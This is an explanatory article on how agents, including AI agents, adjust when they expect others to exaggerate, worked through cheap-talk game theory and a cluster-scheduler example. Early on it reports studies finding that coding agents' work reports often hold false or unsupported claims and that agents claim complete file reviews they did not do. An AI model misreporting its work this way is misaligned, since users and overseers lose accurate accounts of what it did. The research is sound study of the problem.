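# How AI agents respond when they expect other agents to misreport

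## What does it mean to respond to misreporting that one expects?

An AI agent is a program, now usually built around a large language model, that carries out a task by taking actions such as running commands, searching, sending messages and placing orders. Agents that share a task or a machine have to exchange information. For example, one agent knows how long its job will run or whether its tests passed, and another has to make a decision that depends on this. A report is a statement about something that the agent making it knows and others do not. A misreport is a report that differs from what that agent believes. The agent that makes the report is the sender, and the agent that acts on it is the reader (economists say "receiver").

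A reader that suspects exaggeration can correct for it. Senders that know about the correction then have a reason to write differently, even if they never exaggerated. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, is the usual tool for working out the effects of such expectations. *Game-Theoretic Lens on LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Hao, Ding and colleagues, 2026) uses it to survey systems of language-model agents, sorting the research by players, strategies, payoffs and information. Reports matter because the players hold different information, and a sender can inform or mislead a reader only about things the reader doesn't already know.

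AI agents already rely on each other's reports in several kinds of work. In the research system described in *HTN-Orchestrate* (2026), an orchestrating agent assigns parts of an investigation to worker agents and uses their reports to decide how to proceed. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, agents running on its Claude model offered goods, bid and closed sales with one another in a Slack channel, and no human intervened once trading had begun. A coding agent that resumes a job in a new session relies on the record of earlier work, and that record is often wrong. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37.24% of 435 work reports from real development sessions. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked twelve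 models to review sets of files. The agents left at least one file unopened in 67.9% of runs, and in 80.4% of those incomplete runs the final response either claimed a complete review or did not mention the unopened files. Smyth and colleagues also quote Anthropic's acknowledgement that its Opus 5 model "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them".

Both teams compared the reports with logs of what the agents did. This comparison doesn't establish what the agents believed, so some of these false claims may be mistakes. A reader that only wants the right answer can correct for the average error whatever its cause. But the cause matters for predicting how senders will react to the correction, because an agent that exaggerates on purpose may exaggerate more, while a mistaken agent keeps making the same mistake.

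### A scheduler and its agents

Large shared computers offer a convenient case because each report is a single number. Before running a job, a user declares how many processors it needs, how much memory, and its walltime, the longest it may run. A program called a scheduler then decides when each job runs. Agents are now heavy users of these machines. In *Towards Efficient HPC Systems for Agents*, Zheng, Marthen and colleagues (2026) logged a Harvard cluster for about four weeks in July 2026. Users running coding agents made up 19.5% of observed users and submitted 55.8% of the jobs.

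Users have reason to pad their walltime requests, which set how long their jobs may run. *SafeWall* (Xu, Papka and Lan, 2026) explains that the scheduler kills a job that reaches its limit, wasting the work done so far, so users ask for more time than they expect to need. This padding mostly harms others in the queue, because the scheduler fills idle gaps with short jobs and a job that looks longer than it is may no longer fit. The padded requests are still informative. *TARE* (2026), a study of how to evaluate runtime predictions, finds that users' estimates are especially valuable for the jobs that consume the most. Ignoring the requests would lose that information, so there is reason to correct them instead.

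Suppose each agent sends the scheduler one number, the computing time its job needs, and the scheduler tries to set aside an amount as close as possible to the true need. Sending the number is free and commits nobody to anything, and the scheduler cannot check it. Economists call such reports cheap talk. (Real walltime requests don't fully fit this definition, because the number becomes a hard limit and the accounts later show how long the job ran.) Some agents may want more time than they need, because spare time is useful to them. An agent's bias, usually written *b*, is the difference between the amount it would like the scheduler to set aside and the true need. A strategic agent misreports whenever doing so moves the reader, here the scheduler, towards the agent's own aim. A naive reader takes every report at face value.

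A best response is the choice that serves an agent best, given what it expects the others to do. That expectation may be wrong. For example, a scheduler that expects every agent to pad its request by 20 units, and so cuts each request by 20, harms honest agents by giving them 20 units less than they need. An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which each is a best response to the others, so the agents' expectations are correct and no agent gains by changing its strategy alone.

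### One inflated report in ten

Ten agents report their needs to a scheduler. Nine state exactly what they need, and one adds 20 units. The scheduler knows these proportions, perhaps from past records, but cannot tell which report is inflated.

If it takes all ten at face value, it makes nine errors of zero and one error of 20. The usual yardstick for such errors is the mean squared error, which punishes a large miss far more than several small ones. Here it is 400 divided by ten, or 40. Now let the scheduler subtract some amount *d* from every report. The nine honest reports come out *d* too low and the inflated one 20 − *d* too high, so the mean squared error is

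0.9*d*² + 0.1(20 − *d*)² = 40 − 4*d* + *d*².

This is smallest at *d* = 2, which is also the average inflation across the ten reports, and there it equals 36.

| The scheduler subtracts | Honest reports read | The inflated report reads | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | correctly | 20 too high | 40 |
| 2 | 2 too low | 18 too high | 36 |
| 4 | 4 too low | 16 too high | 40 |
| 20 | 20 too low | correctly | 360 |

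Correcting a report for the distortion one expects in it is called discounting, and it helps rather little here. A deduction of 4 does no better than trusting everybody, and anything larger does worse. Discounting works better when more of the agents exaggerate by the same amount. If a share *p* of reports carries the same inflation and the rest carry none, the best deduction removes a share *p* of the squared error, which is a tenth here, half if every second agent inflates, and all of it if every agent does.

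The small gain is also oddly distributed. The scheduler now sets aside the right total, but the inflating agent still receives 18 units more than it needs. That excess comes from the nine honest agents, which each receive 2 units less than they need.

When the scheduler reads a request for 50, it has grounds to think that the job needs 50 with probability 0.9 and 30 with probability 0.1. The corrected figure of 48 is the average of these, not a conclusion about what the job needs. (This assumes that the size of a request is no evidence of whether it is inflated. If no job could need more than 100 units, a request for 115 would have to be inflated.) The average is the best single figure when errors in either direction are equally harmful, but on a real cluster they are not. A scheduler that enforced the corrected figure as a hard limit would kill all nine honest jobs 2 units before they finished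 and let the inflated job run to the end.

Romero-Ugalde, Faqir-Rhazoui and colleagues (2026) found something similar in real job records. In *Evaluating Runtime Prediction and Conservative Walltime Policies in HPC Systems*, they replayed the records of two supercomputers, Fugaku and Eagle, under different rules for trimming the time that jobs request. Cutting every request by 20% closed 26% of the gap between requested and actual time on Fugaku but terminated 8% of the jobs. On Eagle, the same cut closed 23% of the gap and terminated 2.3% of the jobs. A more careful rule closed 20% of the gap on Fugaku and 26% on Eagle, and terminated fewer than 1% of jobs on either machine. It predicts each job's running time from the previous month's jobs and cuts a request only when the prediction is less than a tenth of it, and never by more than half. For kinds of job not in its data, it first raises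 the prediction by half. Xu and colleagues instead fit the safety margin to each user's own record, because some users' requests are riskier to trim than others'.

These refinements avoid the difficulty of the one-in-ten case by using evidence other than the report, so the reader can partly tell which requests have slack. But the users in the replayed records were not facing the new rules, so a replay cannot show what they would have asked for had they known the scheduler would trim their requests.

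### How the others can respond

The reader responds by deducting 2, so an honest agent that requests 50 now receives 48. Honest agents can react to this in two quite different ways.

An honest agent can change its actions without changing its reports. It might save its progress more often so that it loses little work if stopped early, break the job into pieces, or move it to another machine. In a team of agents, it might redo a colleague's work because it no longer trusts the colleague's account. Zheng and colleagues saw agents adapt in a related way. The agents were more than twice as common on the cluster's test queue as on the cluster overall, which fits a preference for queues with quick turnaround. That pattern need not be a response to misreporting, but an agent that expects its reports to be discounted could adapt in the same way.

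An honest agent can also change its reports. An agent that needs 50 asks for 52, the scheduler subtracts 2, and the agent gets 50. The agent doesn't want more than it needs, but its report is now as false as that of an agent that exaggerates slightly. Subtracting 2 was right only while nine in ten agents reported their true needs, so if the honest agents all start adding 2, the scheduler has to recalculate how much to subtract.

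The original arrangement is therefore an equilibrium only if the honest agents care about something besides getting 50. Subtracting 2 is a best response to their reports, but an agent that cared only about getting 50 would ask for more than 50 to offset the subtraction.

### Truth-committed and well-meaning agents

"Honest" can describe two dispositions, which produce different reports when the reader discounts what it is told. A truth-committed agent reports what it believes regardless of the consequences. A well-meaning agent wants the reader to reach the right conclusion and may misstate something to bring that about. The two behave identically with a reader that takes reports at face value. But suppose each agent is 80% sure of an answer and the reader subtracts ten percentage points from any stated confidence. The truth-committed agent says 80%, so the reader acts on 70%, while the well-meaning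 agent says 90% so that the reader will act on 80%.

The claim that distortion spreads from a few dishonest agents to the honest ones therefore means something different for each kind of honest agent. A truth-committed agent by definition keeps reporting truthfully, but readers can misjudge its reports, and it can change its actions as a result. A well-meaning agent can also distort its own reports. An experiment in which honest agents kept reporting accurately would count against the claim about well-meaning agents, but not against the claim about truth-committed agents' actions.

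An outsider could not tell the well-meaning agent from a strategic one by a single report, because both say 90% when they believe 80%. Once the reader stops discounting and both agents know it, the well-meaning agent goes back to saying 80%, but the strategic agent keeps exaggerating because the reader is now easier to mislead.

### Is the adjusted report a lie?

By the definitions in *Lying and Deception in Games* (Sobel, 2019), the agent asking for 52 is lying, even though it misleads nobody. A message is a lie if its accepted meaning rules out what the sender believes to be true, however the audience takes it. It is deceptive if it leaves the audience with beliefs further from the truth than some other message would have. The paper's examples of lies that need not deceive are sellers' inflated claims and overgenerous letters of recommendation, because readers who fully expect the inflation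 allow for it.

Whether a padded request is a lie then depends on its accepted meaning. If a walltime request means "my job will take this long", most padded requests are lies. If it means "my job will take no longer than this", they are true, though not the whole truth in Sobel's terms. Xu and colleagues describe the requests as conservative upper bounds, which supports the second reading. In the simplified case, the number states how much the agent needs, so an agent that needs 50 lies if it reports 52.

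It is less clear whether the false report of 52 also deceives the scheduler. Under Sobel's formal definition it is deceptive, although it does no damage. Sobel calls a message damaging if it leads the reader to a worse decision than another available message would have. The truthful report of 50 is damaging in this sense, because it would lead the scheduler to set aside 48, while the report of 52 leads it to set aside exactly the 50 needed. The report of 52 is deceptive because a scheduler that reads it, and still thinks nine agents in ten report plainly, believes that the job needs either 52 or 32 and gives no weight to 50. This odd result arises because the definition treats all wrong beliefs alike, including near misses. Sobel suggests that where the possibilities have a natural order, as amounts of computing time do, one could count nearness to the truth instead.

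Sobel also considers senders whose words change on the way to the audience, through noise or a difference of dialect. A sender who knows how the words will change may be able to choose ones that reach the audience as something close to the truth, and one could then judge whether the sender lied by what the audience hears. A discount that everyone knows about works much like a dialect, so asking for 52 is the accurate way to ask for 50 if we judge the request by what the scheduler acts on.

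## How much can a reader learn from a sender known to be biased?

A discount that both sides know about lets the reader interpret a report correctly only if the sender wants the reader to learn the truth. An agent that wants 12 units more than it needs will inflate its report further to offset the discount. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) introduced the standard model of this conflict, which has one sender and one reader. The reader knows exactly how biased the sender is, so it doesn't face the uncertainty about who is exaggerating that made the one-in-ten case hard.

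In the version that most later work uses, the sender sees a number *x*, called the state, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The sender sends a cheap-talk message, and the reader chooses an action *a*, also a number. The reader loses (*a* − *x*)² and the sender loses (*a* − *x* − *b*)², so the reader wants *a* to equal *x* and the sender wants it to equal *x* + *b*. If 1 stands for 100 units of computing time, a job with *x* = 0.30 needs 30 units, and an agent with *b* = 0.12 wants 42 units for it.

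The two sides agree that bigger jobs should get more time and differ only about how much. This partial agreement is essential for the sender's reports to be informative. A lecture on the model from MIT OpenCourseWare (2025) contrasts it with an employer who asks applicants how good they are. Everyone claims to be good, so the answers carry no information. An agent that always wanted more time would be in the applicants' position, but a sender in Crawford and Sobel's model can get too much as well as too little.

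### Why "truth plus *b*" cannot last

Suppose the true value is *x* and the sender wants the reader to believe it is *x* + *b*. If the reader takes reports at face value, the sender reports *x* + *b* and gets what it wants. A reader that knows *b* will subtract it, so the sender does better to report *x* + 2*b*. If the reader then subtracts 2*b*, the sender adds 3*b*, and so on without end.

No equilibrium reveals the state exactly as long as *b* is above zero, however clever the code. Suppose the reader could work out *x* exactly from the messages. It would then set *a* = *x*, so a sender whose job needs 30 units could send the message for a job needing 42 and receive 42, its ideal amount. An equilibrium can still use a code so coarse that the sender cannot raise the action by just the amount it wants.

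### How the intervals arise

Crawford and Sobel showed that every equilibrium has this coarse form. The sender divides the range into intervals and in effect reports only which interval *x* is in. (Kono and Kandori (2021) found mistakes in the proof that such equilibria exist and repaired it. The theorem stands.)

Take two intervals that meet at *t*, with the messages "low" and "high". A reader that hears "low" knows only that *x* is between 0 and *t*, so its best action is the midpoint, *t*/2. After "high" its best action is (1 + *t*)/2. A sender exactly at the boundary has to be indifferent between the two messages. If it preferred "high", so would senders slightly below it, and the boundary would not stay where it was. The boundary sender wants *t* + *b*, so that value must lie halfway between the two actions:

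*t* + *b* = ½[*t*/2 + (1 + *t*)/2] = *t*/2 + ¼, which gives *t* = ½ − 2*b*.

The same reasoning works at every boundary when there are more intervals. Let an interval of length *L* end at *t* and the next one, of length *M*, begin there. The reader's two actions are *t* − *L*/2 and *t* + *M*/2. Their distances from the sender's ideal, *t* + *b*, are *L*/2 + *b* and *M*/2 − *b*, and these are equal when

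*M* = *L* + 4*b*.

Each interval is therefore 4*b* longer than the one below it. A sender at the boundary between two intervals prefers the higher message unless the response to it would be far higher than the sender wants, so the upper interval has to be long enough to put its midpoint that high. As a result, low reports are more precise than high ones.

The growing lengths also limit the number of intervals. If the first of *N* intervals has length *L*, the lengths add up to *NL* + 2*bN*(*N* − 1), which must equal 1. Since *L* is positive, 2*bN*(*N* − 1) must be less than 1. Two intervals are possible only if *b* is below 1/4, three only if it is below 1/12, and four only if it is below 1/24. In *Truthful AI Advisors*, Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026) calculated the finest possible division for several biases as a benchmark for testing language models. The first four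 rows below are theirs, and the last follows from the same formulas.

| Bias *b* | Most intervals | Boundaries | Reader's loss | Sender's loss | Sender's loss if the reader knew *x* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.023, 0.086, 0.189, 0.331, 0.514, 0.737 | 0.0033 | 0.0034 | 0.0001 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.010, 0.180, 0.510 | 0.0132 | 0.0148 | 0.0016 |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.013, 0.347 | 0.0263 | 0.0327 | 0.0064 |
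| 0.12 | 2 | 0.260 | 0.0352 | 0.0496 | 0.0144 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | none | 0.0833 | 0.0833 + *b*² | *b*² |

Even a very small bias greatly limits what a reader can learn. A sender that wants one unit in a hundred more than it needs can convey only seven distinct messages, and it loses 34 times as much as it would if the reader knew the truth.

### A bias of 0.12 in full

With *b* = 0.12 the boundary is at 0.5 − 0.24 = 0.26. The reader chooses 0.13 after "low" and 0.63 after "high".

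No sender gains by switching messages. For example, an agent whose job needs 25 units would like 37. Saying "low" gets it 13 units, 24 fewer than it would like, and saying "high" gets it 63, which is 26 more than it would like. It therefore says "low" and gets about half of what it needs. An agent whose job needs 30 units would like 42, which is closer to 63 than to 13, so it says "high" and gets more than twice what it needs.

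The reader's loss follows from a standard fact: if *x* is equally likely to be anywhere in an interval of length *L*, its mean squared distance from the midpoint is *L*²/12. The low interval contains 26% of jobs and the high one 74%, so the loss is

0.26 × 0.26²/12 + 0.74 × 0.74²/12 = 0.0015 + 0.0338 = 0.0352 (after rounding).

Without any reports, the reader would choose 0.5 every time, with an average squared error of 1/12 (0.0833). The typical miss, which is the square root of the average squared error, is about 0.29 without reports and 0.19 with them. Almost all of the error that remains with reports comes from the vague "high" message.

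The reader answers each message with the average of the states behind it, so the reader's errors cancel out and, over many jobs, it sets aside the right total. The sender therefore gains nothing from its bias. If *e* is the reader's error, *a* − *x*, the sender's loss is the average of (*e* − *b*)². Because *e* averages zero, this equals the average of *e*², which is the reader's loss, plus *b*², or 0.0352 + 0.0144 = 0.0496. If the reader could see *x* for itself, the sender would lose only 0.0144.

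The lost precision hurts both sides, and the sender would be better off if it could commit to telling the truth. Promising to be truthful doesn't solve this, because the sender can make the same promise whether or not it intends to keep it. When every agent added the same fixed amount, the reader could remove the whole error by subtracting that amount, because the agents didn't change it in response. Here the sender knows how the reader will correct its report and can adjust the report accordingly.

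### When the reader ignores every report

The model always has another equilibrium, which economists call babbling, in which the reports carry no information. The sender sends the same message whatever it sees, so the reader learns nothing and chooses 0.5. Since the reader will choose 0.5 whatever it hears, the sender has no reason to do anything else.

The MIT lecture notes that the reader also has to ignore messages it never expected to receive. If it answered an unused message with, say, 1/3, then with *b* = 0.12 every sender whose state was below about 0.30 would switch to that message, and the message would become informative.

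Babbling is an equilibrium for every value of the bias *b*, including zero, so even two agents with identical aims could be stuck in it, each behaving sensibly given what the other does. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) matches babbling with an idea from machine learning, a communication channel that the agents ignore. Agents in a trained system may ignore such a channel because none of them has a reason to start using it alone, though an engineer who finds it might suspect a bug.

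Once *b* reaches 0.25, babbling is the only equilibrium if the sender and reader meet only once. *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk* (2025) shows that they can do better when they play repeatedly, since each can punish the other by making communication coarser for a while. Even if they are limited to arrangements they would not both prefer to renegotiate, the best the reader can achieve stays above the babbling level however large the bias becomes. This result relies on the strong assumption that after each round, each player can essentially see the other's full strategy, including what it would have done in other circumstances. A scheduler's accounts, which show how long a job ran, reveal much less.

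### Choosing among several equilibria

There is one equilibrium for each number of intervals up to the maximum, so a bias of 0.12 allows two equilibria and a bias of 0.01 allows seven. We cannot tell which equilibrium the agents will be in just from knowing that they respond optimally to each other.

Before the sender has seen *x*, both sides prefer the equilibrium with the most intervals. Crawford and Sobel proved this under a further condition that the uniform case satisfies. Once the sender has seen *x*, it may prefer a less informative equilibrium. With *b* = 0.12, an agent that needs 35 units (*x* = 0.35) would like 47. It would get 50 in the babbling equilibrium, where the reader ignores all messages, and 63 in the informative one. Across all states, a quarter of senders, those with *x* between 0.195 and 0.445, would get closer to their ideal under babbling. The preference both sides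 share beforehand is therefore not quite enough to determine which equilibrium they play.

*Effective Communication in Cheap-Talk Games* (Gordon, Kartik and colleagues, 2022) discusses two better arguments for the informative equilibrium. One is a test from earlier work: the sender with the lowest state should not wish that the reader knew its state. With *b* = 0.12, this sender wants 0.12. Babbling gives it 0.5, but it would get 0 if the reader knew its state. Since 0 is closer to 0.12, babbling fails the test. The two-interval equilibrium passes because it gives this sender 0.13. Under the same condition as before, only the equilibrium with the most intervals can pass.

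Their own argument assumes that the messages have an order that both sides respect, so that a higher message never indicates a lower state. If each side then repeatedly adopts its best response to what the other did last, the pair converges on the most informative equilibrium from any starting point, provided there are enough messages. For example, with *b* = 0.05 and three messages, the boundaries always end up at 4/30 and 14/30. Babbling does not last because the order gives unused messages a meaning. If every sender uses the middle message, a reader that respects the order must take an unexpected low message to come from the lowest state and an unexpected high one to come from the highest, and some senders will then prefer to send one of those messages.

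This assumption seems reasonable for agents that write in ordinary language, since a request for 80 units already means more than a request for 40. Gordon and colleagues find, however, that a sender with an upward bias uses only the highest messages available. If agents could request any whole number from 0 to 100, those with *b* = 0.12 would request 99 for every job that needs less than 26 units and 100 for every other job. Nearly every request would be an exaggeration, often a large one, but the reader would interpret them all correctly.

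### Do learning algorithms reach these equilibria?

The theory assumes agents that can work all this out. In *Cheap Talking Algorithms*, Condorelli and Furlan (2023) instead tested two simple reinforcement learners, programs that can't reason this way and improve by trial and error from the rewards they receive. The sender keeps a table estimating the reward from each message in each state, and the reader keeps one estimating the reward from each action after each message. After every round, each program moves the estimate it has just used a tenth of the way towards the reward it received. Both mostly choose the option with the highest estimate and sometimes try another, but less often over time. Neither program remembers past rounds except through these estimates.

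The state could take six values, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2. Condorelli and Furlan ran 1,000 simulations at each of 101 biases between 0 and 0.5. Every run converged, typically within a million rounds, and most converged to an equilibrium. For biases between 0.1 and 0.3, that equilibrium was either the most informative one or the next most informative. The programs tended to reach the less informative of the two when the sender was nearly indifferent between them. Above 0.3, babbling is the only equilibrium of this six-state game.

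The programs did less well when the bias was small. With only six states, full honesty is an equilibrium for any bias below 0.1, because overstating by one step would raise the reader's action by 0.2, which overshoots what the sender wants. But the programs reported fully only when the bias was close to zero, and their reports became coarser as it grew. More experimentation during learning brought them closer to the best equilibrium.

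These findings held when Condorelli and Furlan changed the number of states, the number of messages and the shape of the losses, with one exception. When low states were more common than high ones, the reader sometimes did worse than if it had ignored the sender, and the sender did better. This should not happen in equilibrium, because the reader can always ignore the sender. Condorelli and Furlan say they have no convincing explanation, but suspect it happens because the reader sometimes has several equally good actions.

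*The Algorithmic Advantage* (Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen, 2026) uses a similar learning sender, but its reader always knows the sender's current strategy and responds optimally. When the two have the same aims, babbling does not last. If the sender happens to use a message slightly more often in one state, that message shifts the reader's action towards that state. This benefits the sender, so it learns to use the message there more often. In simulations with 21 states, senders that started out babbling came to convey enough information to achieve at least 98% of the possible benefit.

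They never reached 100%, even when they started from complete honesty, because the sender occasionally tried messages at random. The reader allowed for this by moving its action towards the middle of the range, and the sender learned to exaggerate to offset that caution. This sender had no bias, and it behaved like a well-meaning agent whose reports are discounted.

Calvano and colleagues proved that learning with a biased sender never settles on any of Crawford and Sobel's equilibria unless the bias is less than half the gap between neighbouring states. In their simulations, senders in high states all used the same message, while those in lower states kept copying the messages used in the states above them. The meanings of the messages kept shifting, and the reader tracked the changes. At the simulated biases of 0.1 and 0.2, both sender and reader did better on average than in the best equilibrium.

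A biased sender that is still learning can reveal more than the theoretical limit, because that limit applies only once the sender has exploited every opportunity to mislead. A reader that learns quickly benefits from this. Calvano and colleagues' result may differ from Condorelli and Furlan's stable outcomes because the reader learns quickly, or because the sender never entirely stops experimenting. The two set-ups differ in both respects, so comparing them cannot separate the two explanations. Calvano and colleagues conjecture that a reader slower than the sender would learn less, and that communication might even collapse into babbling.

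## Why can exaggeration become the normal way of reporting?

With cheap talk, a sender exaggerates more whenever the reader subtracts more, so exaggeration never settles at a fixed amount. It can settle if exaggerating further eventually makes the sender worse off. *Credulity, lies, and costly talk* (Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani, 2007) shows that this harm can come from readers who believe what they read, or from lying itself. In both cases, reports can routinely exceed the truth by an amount that informed readers know and subtract.

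### Many readers, some of them naive

Suppose an agent sends one report to many readers and cares only about their average action, as a financial analyst might care about the reaction of the whole market. A share *a* of the readers is naive. (In the previous section, *a* stood for the reader's action.) The others are sceptical and subtract an amount *d* from the report. Each reader wants its action to match the true value *x*, and the sender wants the average action to be *x* + *b*.

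If the sender reports *m*, naive readers choose *m* and sceptical readers choose *m* − *d*, so the average action is *m* − (1 − *a*)*d*. The sender gets its ideal average by reporting

*m* = *x* + *b* + (1 − *a*)*d*.

In equilibrium, the sceptical readers subtract exactly what the sender adds. Then *d* = *b* + (1 − *a*)*d*, which gives *d* = *b*/*a*, and the report is

*m* = *x* + *b*/*a*.

Naive readers limit the exaggeration because the sender only has to compensate for the readers who subtract. With *b* = 1 and half the readers naive, the sender adds 1 if nobody subtracts anything. It adds 1.5 once the sceptical readers subtract 1, then 1.75 once they subtract 1.5, and the amount keeps rising towards 2.

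An agent's job needs 30 units, but the agent wants ten schedulers to set aside an average of 31. If one of the ten takes reports at face value and the other nine expect an inflation of 10, the agent reports 40. The nine subtract 10 and set aside 30 each, the tenth sets aside 40, and the average is 31.

The sceptical readers recover the truth exactly, so all the harm falls on the naive ones, and it grows as their share of the readership shrinks. Their squared error is 4 when half the readers are naive and 100 when a tenth are. The average squared error over all readers, *b*²/*a*, also rises, from 2 to 10. Teaching some readers to be sceptical therefore harms the remaining naive readers more than it helps the newly sceptical ones.

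The sender gets the average response it wants, whatever the share of naive readers. In Crawford and Sobel's model, by contrast, the sender only loses from its bias, so a firm would want to remove its own conflicts of interest. Kartik and colleagues point out that a firm with some naive readers may not want to, which could justify forcing it to separate its research from its investment banking.

A sender facing a single reader, who is naive with probability *a*, also inflates by *b*/*a* but fares much worse. Raising the report slightly brings a sceptical reader's action closer to the sender's ideal but pushes a naive reader's action further beyond it. The two effects balance when (1 − *a*)*b* = *a*(*m* − *x* − *b*), which again gives *m* = *x* + *b*/*a*. The sender's expected loss is *b*²(1/*a* − 1). With *b* = 1, the loss is 1 when *a* = 1/2 and 9 when *a* = 1/10. As Kartik and colleagues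 note, the sender only has to think the reader might be naive, so inflated reports can persist even between two fully sceptical agents.

*Naive audience and communication bias* (Ottaviani and Squintani, 2006) shows that Crawford and Sobel's intervals can also persist, without inflation, when naive readers are rare enough. But this happens only if sceptical readers interpret unexpected messages perversely, taking a surprisingly low report as a sign that the true value is high.

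### When lying itself is costly

Now suppose every reader is sceptical, but a sender that reports *m* when the truth is *x* loses *k*(*m* − *x*)² in utility. The loss may come from penalties, from the work of faking evidence or from a dislike of lying. An agent whose developers trained it to avoid false statements might behave as if it faced such a loss.

Let *m*(*x*) be the equilibrium report and *m*′(*x*) its slope. If the sender raises its report by a small amount *ε*, the reader infers a value that is higher by *ε*/*m*′(*x*). The reader's action was *b* below the sender's ideal, so this gains the sender about 2*bε*/*m*′(*x*), while the cost of lying rises by about 2*k*(*m*(*x*) − *x*)*ε*. Setting the two equal gives the differential equation

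*m*′(*x*) · *k*(*m*(*x*) − *x*) = *b*.

For large values of *x*, the report rises one for one with the truth, so *m*′(*x*) is 1 and the inflation is *b*/*k*. Kartik and colleagues assume that the sender reports the truth at the bottom of the scale (*x* = 0), which is the usual convention in such models because readers cannot infer anything lower than zero. The inflation then climbs quickly as *x* increases. With *b* = 1 and *k* = 0.5, it reaches 1 at *x* = 0.39 and 1.8 at *x* = 2.8, and its limit is 2.

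Readers again recover the truth exactly, so the sender gains nothing by exaggerating. In this example it loses 1 because the reader's action is one unit too low for it, and another 2 from lying. But a sender that stopped exaggerating on its own would do worse. If it needs 30 units and reports 30, readers subtract 2 and set aside 28, which is three units below its ideal of 31, so it loses 9 instead of 3. Halving *k*, which halves the loss from a lie of a given size, doesn't help the sender either. Long-run inflation doubles, and so does the sender's total loss from lying, *b*²/*k*.

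### What happens on a scale with a top

These results require a scale with no upper limit, but many reports have a limit. Confidence cannot exceed 100%, and a cluster has only so many processors. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) puts the lying-cost model on a scale from 0 to 1 and proves that the sender cannot reveal every value, however high the cost of lying. Each sender has to claim more than the truth to distinguish itself from senders with slightly lower values, and senders near the top run out of higher values to claim.

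In the equilibria that Kartik studies, senders with low values make inflated claims that readers can decode, and senders with high values all claim the maximum. Kartik's equations give the following results for a bias of 0.12 when all values are equally likely. The first row repeats the best cheap-talk equilibrium from the previous section.

| Cost of lying *k* | Values the reader learns exactly | Share of senders claiming the maximum | Reader's loss |
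|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | not fixed | 0.0352 |
| 0.25 | below 0.561 | 44% | 0.0070 |
| 0.5 | below 0.712 | 29% | 0.0020 |
| 1 | below 0.834 | 17% | 0.0004 |

With *k* = 0.25 and a scale of 100 units, an agent that needs 30 units asks for 66, and the scheduler correctly sets aside 30. Every agent that needs more than about 56 asks for 100. The scheduler cannot tell these agents apart, so it gives each of them 78. An agent that needs 60 gets 18 more than it needs, and one that needs 100 has its job cut short.

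Still, even a modest cost of lying makes reports much more useful than cheap talk. If the scheduler let each agent choose its own allocation, its loss would be *b*², or 0.0144, which is lower than its loss from listening to cheap talk but higher than its loss from listening to agents with *k* = 0.25. When lying costs very little, nearly every sender claims the maximum. Kartik assumes that the same claim can be phrased in many ways, so the wording can still convey some information, divided into intervals much like Crawford and Sobel's.

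Ottaviani and Squintani find the same pattern when the cost comes from a possibly naive reader. Their formulas give these results for a scale of 100 units and a bias of 5:

| Chance that the reader is naive | Inflation of low reports | Values revealed exactly | Typical miss, sceptical reader | Typical miss, naive reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | below 95 | – | 4.9 |
| 1/2 | 10 | below 88 | 1.2 | 9.7 |
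| 1/4 | 20 | below 80 | 2.6 | 18.6 |
| 0 | not fixed | none | 12.6 | – |

A reader does best by being sceptical while others are naive. But if all readers are sceptical, they do worse than if all were naive, because nothing then restrains the sender's exaggeration. Ottaviani and Squintani conclude that teaching readers about biased reports can backfire, while reducing the bias itself does not.

They also compare the theory with a laboratory experiment by Cai and Wang, in which senders with a large bias chose the highest message 57% of the time. As the theory predicts, those messages were less informative than low ones.

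### How competition changed the meaning of a promise

In *Communication in context*, Casella, Kartik and colleagues tested whether people adjust to inflated language. A receiver decided whether to play with a sender. If the receiver declined, each got $2; otherwise, the sender got $10 to split between them as the sender wished. Before the receiver decided, the sender made a non-binding promise, "If you decide to play with me, I will give you x dollars". In a second version, two senders made promises and the receiver could choose one or neither.

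In the laboratory, 78 people played the version with one sender and 111 played the version with two. They played eight rounds, with new partners each time and no feedback on what senders had given. Casella and colleagues also asked receivers how much they expected to get and paid them for accurate answers. Nearly 1,000 more people played a single round online for smaller sums.

Competition raised the average offer from $4.90 to $5.90 across all laboratory rounds, and from the equivalent of $4.75 to $5.15 online. But competition did not significantly change what senders gave, what receivers expected or how often they agreed to play.

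Competition changed what an offer of $6 meant. Without competition, senders rarely offered $6, and more than half of those who did gave nothing. With competition, fewer than a fifth of those who offered $6 gave nothing. Receivers in the laboratory most often expected $5 after a $6 offer made under competition, and their expectations were statistically indistinguishable from those after a $5 offer without competition. Casella and colleagues summarise this as "6 is the new 5". Receivers discounted the higher offers but did not ignore them. They did this even in the first round, which suggests that they worked out the new meaning from the situation instead of learning it from experience.

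However, the one-dollar shift did not hold across the whole scale. In the competitive laboratory rounds, 21% of offers were for $7, but the senders who made them gave little, and receivers did not find them persuasive. Online participants were also more literal. After a $6 offer under competition, 44% of online receivers expected exactly $6, their most common answer. The online setting was quicker and less interactive, and Casella and colleagues suggest that the competition may have been less noticeable there.

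The receivers also inferred only the average payment behind a promise. When a lone sender promised $5, the receiver usually got either $5 or nothing, and could not tell in advance which it would be. Promises also differ from reports of facts because a sender can make a promise true by keeping it.

### Is inflation harmless if everyone can decode it?

If every reader subtracts the right amount from an exaggerated report, the exaggeration seems no worse than a change of units. *Truth and Deception* (Bertomeu and Cheynel, 2026) gives this view some support.

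In one model, the literal answer to a question differs from what the reader needs to know, and only the sender knows the difference. For example, a form might have a field for the longest a job could run, although the likely run time would be more useful for scheduling. The sender wants the reader to believe in a high value, but is penalized both for departing from the literal answer and for leaving the reader with a wrong belief. If the first penalty is high, the sender gives the literal answer, leaving the difference uncorrected. If it is low, the sender corrects for the difference and adds a large, uniform exaggeration that readers can remove.

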